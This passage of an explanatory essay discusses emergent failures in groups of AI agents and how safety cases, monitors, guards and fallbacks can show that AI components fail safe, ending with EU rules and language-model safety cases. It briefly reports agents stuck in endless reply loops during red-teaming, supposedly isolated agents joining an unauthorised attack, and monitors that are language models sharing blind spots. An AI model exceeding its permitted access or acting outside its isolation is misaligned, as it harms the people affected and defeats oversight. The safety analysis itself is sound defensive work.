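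*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) gives a clear example of emergent behaviour. In groups of 24 agents, two agents at a time each chose a name from a list and earned points if their choices matched. Each agent was given only the history of its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared name. They also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents showed no preference, so testing one agent would not have revealed the bias. The names were harmless, and the models are now old, but a group could acquire a more serious bias in the same way.

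In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Accepting a decent first offer does little harm to one customer, but if all customers do it, sellers have little reason to improve their offers.

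The way agents are connected affects how far mistakes spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. By its measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinating agent managed the others. A coordinator improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, which agents could divide among themselves. On tasks that required a long sequence of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

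*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of agents working in teams and sorted their failures into 14 types. Roughly a third of the failures arose from interactions between agents. For example, one agent had the format that a login required but did not pass it on, and the agent in charge did not request it. Many of the other failures came from poor instructions or weak checking.

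In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of computers, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one test, two agents that had been told to respond to each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days. Each reply followed the instructions, but neither agent had a rule for ending the exchange. The study describes selected cases, so it can't show how common such loops are.

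Separation between agents can also fail outside such studies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had joined in an unauthorised attack in July.

### Another meaning of "emergent"

Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that are absent in small models and appear in larger ones, as Wei and colleagues did in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That use of the word describes how a model's abilities change with its size, whereas a group's behaviour can change even if every model in it stays the same.

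Some of these abilities may seem sudden only because of how researchers score them, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of tasks, while one that does so 90% of the time solves 35%. The share of solved tasks can therefore jump even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Scoring each step separately would help to predict the jump, but it would not show what happens when several agents interact.

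### What developers can find in advance

Leveson's questions can expose some bad interactions before the system runs. A developer might ask what happens if an agent approves a payment twice, or if two agents each wait for the other's permission. The method works best with few agents, each with a narrow set of commands. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 1,000 form 499,500, and some problems involve more than two agents. *Safety* notes that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

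Simulations can reveal interactions that nobody thought to look for, as in the experiments with names and markets. This only works if the simulated agents respond to each other as the real ones would, which may stop being true after an update to one model.

In a staged deployment, developers start with a few vehicles or agents and add more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from an early surprise and can reveal common problems. But some interactions happen only in large groups. Eight robotaxis can't overwhelm the remote staff the way 800 can, so a problem may first appear at the stage where it does the most harm.

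Rare conditions are also hard to catch in a trial. If a city has a major power cut about once a year, a one-month trial has an 8% chance of including one. US regulators approved the price bands for shares as a pilot scheme in 2012, but Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund manager BlackRock, call 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess the reforms made after the 2010 crash.

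Developers can deliberately cause small failures instead of waiting for a crisis. *Safety* suggests feeding wrong predictions into a running system to check that it stays safe. A developer could likewise stop a tenth of the agents at once, in a setting where no one can get hurt, and count how many others then stop or misbehave. Repeating the test with larger groups and heavier workloads would show whether *R* is rising towards 1. This test would not have found the fault at Fort Totten, where the trouble appeared at one power setting and disappeared at a slightly higher one.

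## How can a safety case show that an AI component fails safe?

Tests and simulations miss some failures, so whoever approves a system has to decide with incomplete evidence. A safety case arranges that evidence into an argument that outsiders can check.

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on city pavements. Each robot weighs 50 kilograms and travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images so the robot can steer around them. The dangerous malfunction is a miss, where the network reports a clear path although someone is in the way. A laser scanner acts as the monitor. It can't recognise people, but if it detects something solid within 2 metres where the network reports a clear path, it triggers the fallback, which is to brake to a stop.

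The company's main claim is that missed detections will make a robot drive into someone at most twice in 100,000 hours of driving. It supports this with five smaller claims:

- A robot that has stopped is in a safe state.
- The scanner detects at least 99% of dangerous misses in time.
- The brakes fail at most once in 1,000 stops.
- The causes of a miss don't also disable the scanner or the brakes.
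- The robot stays within the places, speeds and weather that the company has tested.

All these figures are invented, but they show how much evidence even a simple case needs.

### How the numbers combine

A dangerous malfunction leads to a collision if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor detects it but the fallback fails:

dangerous failures per hour = *λ* × [(1 − *C*) + *C* × *q*]

Here *λ* is the number of dangerous malfunctions per hour, *C* is the monitor's coverage and *q* is the chance that the fallback fails. If the network has one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, the rate is

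0.001 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001] ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000 hours. This is within the company's limit of two, and misses that the scanner fails to detect account for 91% of it. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| Change | Dangerous failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Brakes never fail | 1.00 |
| Network has half as many dangerous misses | 0.55 |
| Coverage rises to 99.9% | 0.20 |
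| Coverage falls to 95% | 5.10 |

The company should spend most of its effort on the scanner, because the main claim would no longer hold if coverage fell by four percentage points, and even perfect brakes would barely help.

A rate this low can still mean frequent collisions. If 500 robots each drive ten hours a day, the fleet will hit someone about every 18 days. At walking pace, many of those people would get only a bruise, but a frail person could fall and break a hip. The company has to justify its limit by the injuries it expects, which the formula leaves out.

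### How many tests are enough

Suppose a device fails with probability *p* each time it operates. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below *p*, engineers need enough tests that a device with probability *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

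For a failure chance below 1 in 10,000, this gives about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,400 if one fails.

The claim about the robot's brakes needs about 3,000 stops without a failure, which a test rig could perform in 50 hours at one stop a minute. Coverage of 99% is much harder to establish, because each test needs a dangerous miss for the scanner to detect. The company would need 299 dangerous misses, all detected. At one per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 299,000 hours of driving, so the company will probably have to stage most of them.

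The company could skip the smaller claims and test the main one directly by driving 150,000 hours without a collision caused by a missed detection. The fleet would drive that many hours in 30 days, but the public would be the test subjects. A good robot could also fail the test. At the calculated rate of 1.1 failures in 100,000 hours, the fleet has only a 19% chance of completing 150,000 hours without a failure.

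These figures hold only if the tests represent real use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers have to choose tests at random from the conditions the system will meet, in the right proportions, and judge each result correctly. They also have to show that the future will resemble the past, which may no longer be true after a software update. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that typical benchmarks for AI systems don't meet this standard. Thirty thousand images taken on a few sunny afternoons would also fall short if the system has to work in other weather or at night.

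### Where the robot's case is weakest

Stopping is about as safe as the company claims on a wide pavement, but on a narrow one a stopped robot could force a wheelchair user into the road. Stopping while crossing a road is a bigger problem. An 8-metre road takes 5.3 seconds to cross, so a robot that crosses six an hour spends 0.9% of its time in traffic. If the scanner raises one false alarm every ten hours, and alarms are equally likely everywhere, the robot will stop in the road 89 times in 100,000 hours. Those stops could easily be more dangerous than the collisions the scanner prevents. The company could exclude crossings from the claim, or write a separate safety case for them with a different fallback.

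Coverage is hard to measure because the company's records may omit the misses that matter most, those that the scanner also fails to detect. Suppose the network has 1,000 dangerous misses, and the scanner detects 990 of them. If the robot records a miss only when the scanner disagrees with the network, the log contains only those 990, and coverage looks like 100%. To find the other ten, people would have to review video from the drives or investigate reported collisions. Staged tests avoid this problem, but they include only the kinds of pedestrian and obstacle that the engineers thought of.

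The National Academies find the same weakness in monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can set aside some unusual objects during training and measure how many the monitor later detects. The result is valid only if those objects resemble the ones the system will encounter after deployment, which nobody can check in advance.

The brakes are the easiest part to justify, especially if springs apply them and an electric current holds them off, so that a power cut stops the robot. But 3,000 stops with new brakes on a dry rig are weak evidence about worn brakes in winter. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops in about 1 metre. On ice, braking might drop to 0.5 metres per second squared, and the robot would then need 2.7 metres, which is more than the 2 metres at which the scanner reacts.

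To support its claim of independence, the company can point to separate sensors, processors and power supplies, and it can disable each part to see whether the others keep working. But heavy rain might affect both the camera and the scanner. Suppose half of the network's dangerous misses happen in heavy rain, when the scanner's coverage falls to 90%. Overall coverage is then 94.5%, and the robot has 5.6 dangerous failures in 100,000 hours, nearly three times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can fully establish independence, though tests can justify modest confidence in it or show that failures are not independent. The company would have to measure coverage in rain separately, or keep the robots indoors when it rains.

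A thermometer, a rain sensor and a speed limiter can enforce some of the robot's limits, but limits on location are harder to enforce. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, so it can't confirm that the robot is on a 2-metre pavement and not in the road beside it. The streets also change after the tests, for example when a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

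For this reason, the company needs to keep checking its assumptions after deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements that cast doubt on a claim in the safety case if they cross a threshold. One of their examples is a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Coming closer harms no one by itself, but it happens much more often than a collision and so gives an earlier warning. A single vehicle that does it repeatedly may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does it, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

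### Treating a network's errors as random

The testing formula assumes that the tests are independent. This is risky for a neural network, which normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explicitly makes this assumption in its study of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign.

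At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The system has to detect the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The safety target allows the system to miss a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

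Pai treats each image like the toss of a biased coin. If the network misses the sign in an image with probability *p*, the chance of at least seven misses in 12 images is

*P*(no warning) = the sum, for *m* from 7 to 12, of [12! / (*m*! × (12 − *m*)!)] × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵐ

If *p* is 10%, the system misses about one sign in 20,000, well within the target. It would still meet the target if *p* were about 12.4%. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, a modest standard given the system's low failure rate.

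But consecutive images are nearly identical, so dirt on the sign that causes one miss will probably cause several. Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Pai adds that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the finished system with realistic sequences of images, whose errors may be related.

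In an extreme case where the assumption fails, the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and finds every other sign every time. It misses the sign in 10% of images, exactly as permitted, but the pilot gets no warning for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the safety target. Missing one sign in 5,000 in all 12 images would use up everything the target allows, even if the network made no other errors.

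The limit of 10% per image therefore can't guarantee the safety target, even though Pai derived it from that target. The defence based on random errors doesn't help, because real errors can be much closer to the worst case than random ones. Pai's second defence, that the system as a whole must also meet the target, is stronger because tests on complete approaches would reveal shared errors. By the testing formula, showing that the system meets the target takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, and 12 images of one sign count as a single test.

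Pai's system only assists a pilot who also watches for signs, and the safety assessment rates a missed warning as minor. The same mistake would matter more in a robot with no driver. If the robot's network processes ten images a second, a test on a million images covers only about 28 hours of driving, and many of the images show the same few people.

### Guarding the model or trusting it

Engineers don't rely on testing alone for aircraft either. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a catastrophic failure should occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, and flying one aircraft for that long would take around 115,000 years. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even.

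Engineers who understand how a system works can improve those odds by examining it for faults. If this makes them 95% confident that it has none, *n* hours without a failure can justify a prediction about the next 10*n* hours. They can then start with a small fleet and use its record to support a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this approach is unavailable for neural networks, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to have that confidence beforehand.

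They therefore want a safety case to rely as little as possible on the learned component. A simpler checker, which they call a guard, should be able to overrule it. Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area. Ordinary navigation equipment and controls can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back. The safety case then needs strong evidence only for the guard, even if the AI flies badly.

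On a road, a guard that uses no machine learning is much cruder, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers. Nuclear plants already have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers verify to the highest standard. A car could similarly have a learned driving system, a separate learned system that looks only for danger, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box that the car can drive over. The emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle and stop the car abruptly, but the middle layer could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. The safety case depends on the brake, and the learned layers ensure that the car rarely needs it.

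The opposing approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and analysis. The National Academies recommend guards and fallbacks, but they also want developers to redesign learned components so that their accuracy is verified across all their operating conditions. They suggest dividing those conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. Developers would set a required accuracy for each scenario, collect enough training data to reach it, and have a separate team gather the test data. Good results in common scenarios could then no longer offset poor results in rare ones.

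The best argument for this approach is that a simple guard misses too many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite a classification of car accidents with 37 categories, and emergency braking helps with only some of them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with better perception could also detect danger sooner and respond more gently.

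However, good sensors are of little use if the software can't consistently identify what they detect. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that braked for any solid object in the car's path would not have needed to classify her. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that methods of combining sensor data have improved since then, but say that nobody knows how to guarantee the results.

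A guard suits the delivery robot well, because the robot is slow and the scanner can detect most of the things it might hit. But the company still has to rely on the network to some extent. If it assumed one dangerous miss an hour instead of one every 1,000 hours, the scanner and brakes together would have to fail no more than twice in 100,000 malfunctions. To show that, the company would have to test them on about 150,000 malfunctions without a failure.

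Relying a little on each part takes far less testing. About 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous miss would support the figure for the network, 299 staged misses would support the one for the scanner, and 3,000 stops would support the one for the brakes. None of these tests could support the main claim alone, but the formula multiplies their results together. However, the argument then depends heavily on independence, which is the hardest claim to prove. With 95% confidence in each of the three figures, there is also up to a 15% chance that at least one part is less reliable than its figure.

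### What standards and laws require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, comes closest to requiring a safety case like the robot's. According to the National Academies, developers must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and document their design decisions, risk assessments and tests. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

Two international documents deal with AI more specifically. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers ways to keep a learned component within safe limits, including supervising it with a simpler function and switching to a backup. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. It would be a useful template for the delivery company, although a pavement robot isn't a road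 vehicle in the usual sense.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Under one of its measures, organisations should demonstrate that a system can "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. This is the right goal for a pedestrian detector, but the measure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

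The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it allows a fail-safe plan without requiring one, and it sets no maximum failure rate. *Article 15*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but an accuracy figure doesn't show what happens when the system is wrong.

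Article 14, on human oversight, is more specific. Where appropriate, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Stopping the delivery robot safely is easy on a pavement and much harder halfway across a road. The article assumes that a safe state is available, which the developer still has to show.

Neither article applies yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

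The same law removed machinery, probably including the delivery robot, from the direct scope of these requirements. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. These rules will cover a machine only if it belongs to a category that normally needs an independent assessment and its AI either serves a safety purpose or could endanger people or property if it fails. The department expects few current products to qualify.

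The robot's pedestrian detector clearly meets the condition about safety because it keeps the robot from hitting people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI that only provides convenience or automation. It is less clear whether the robot needs an independent assessment. The machinery regulation's list includes safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", and it is debatable whether this covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

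Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because a failure of AI in machinery can injure or kill workers. The UK department describes the change as a way to avoid duplicate rules while keeping the same protections. Whether the protections stay the same will depend largely on how closely the Commission's new rules follow the AI Act.

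### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Some developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind agents, also publish arguments that a new model is safe enough to release. These arguments are harder to complete than a safety case for a robot with one job because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on every task people might give it and every setting where they might use it.

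They also criticise work that warns of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) but offers only weak evidence of safety, such as ordinary tests and red teams (people who try to make a system misbehave). Such work often doesn't analyse the steps by which the model could cause harm. A red team that finds nothing has shown that the model withstood those particular attempts. Those attempts aren't a random sample of real use, so they can't substitute for the 30,000 trials in the testing formula.

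Some of the claims in the robot's safety case are hard to support for a language model. A developer can limit what its own service allows, but if customers connect the model to their own tools, the developer can't know whether a safe state exists for each task. Stopping an agent is harmless if it has just drafted an email, but may leave a database unusable if the agent is halfway through moving it. The developer can measure a monitor's coverage of known kinds of misbehaviour, but the result may not hold for other kinds. If the monitor is another language model, its independence is also doubtful, because such models often make the same mistakes.

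The fallback is easier to test, at least when ordinary software withholds a result or blocks a command. A company that uses the model for one purpose can also fill some of the other gaps in its safety case. For example, if its agent can only issue refunds of up to $100, the company can list the harmful outcomes, test the payment limit, and work out how much money could be lost before someone stops the agent. This safety case would cover only the model's use for refunds.
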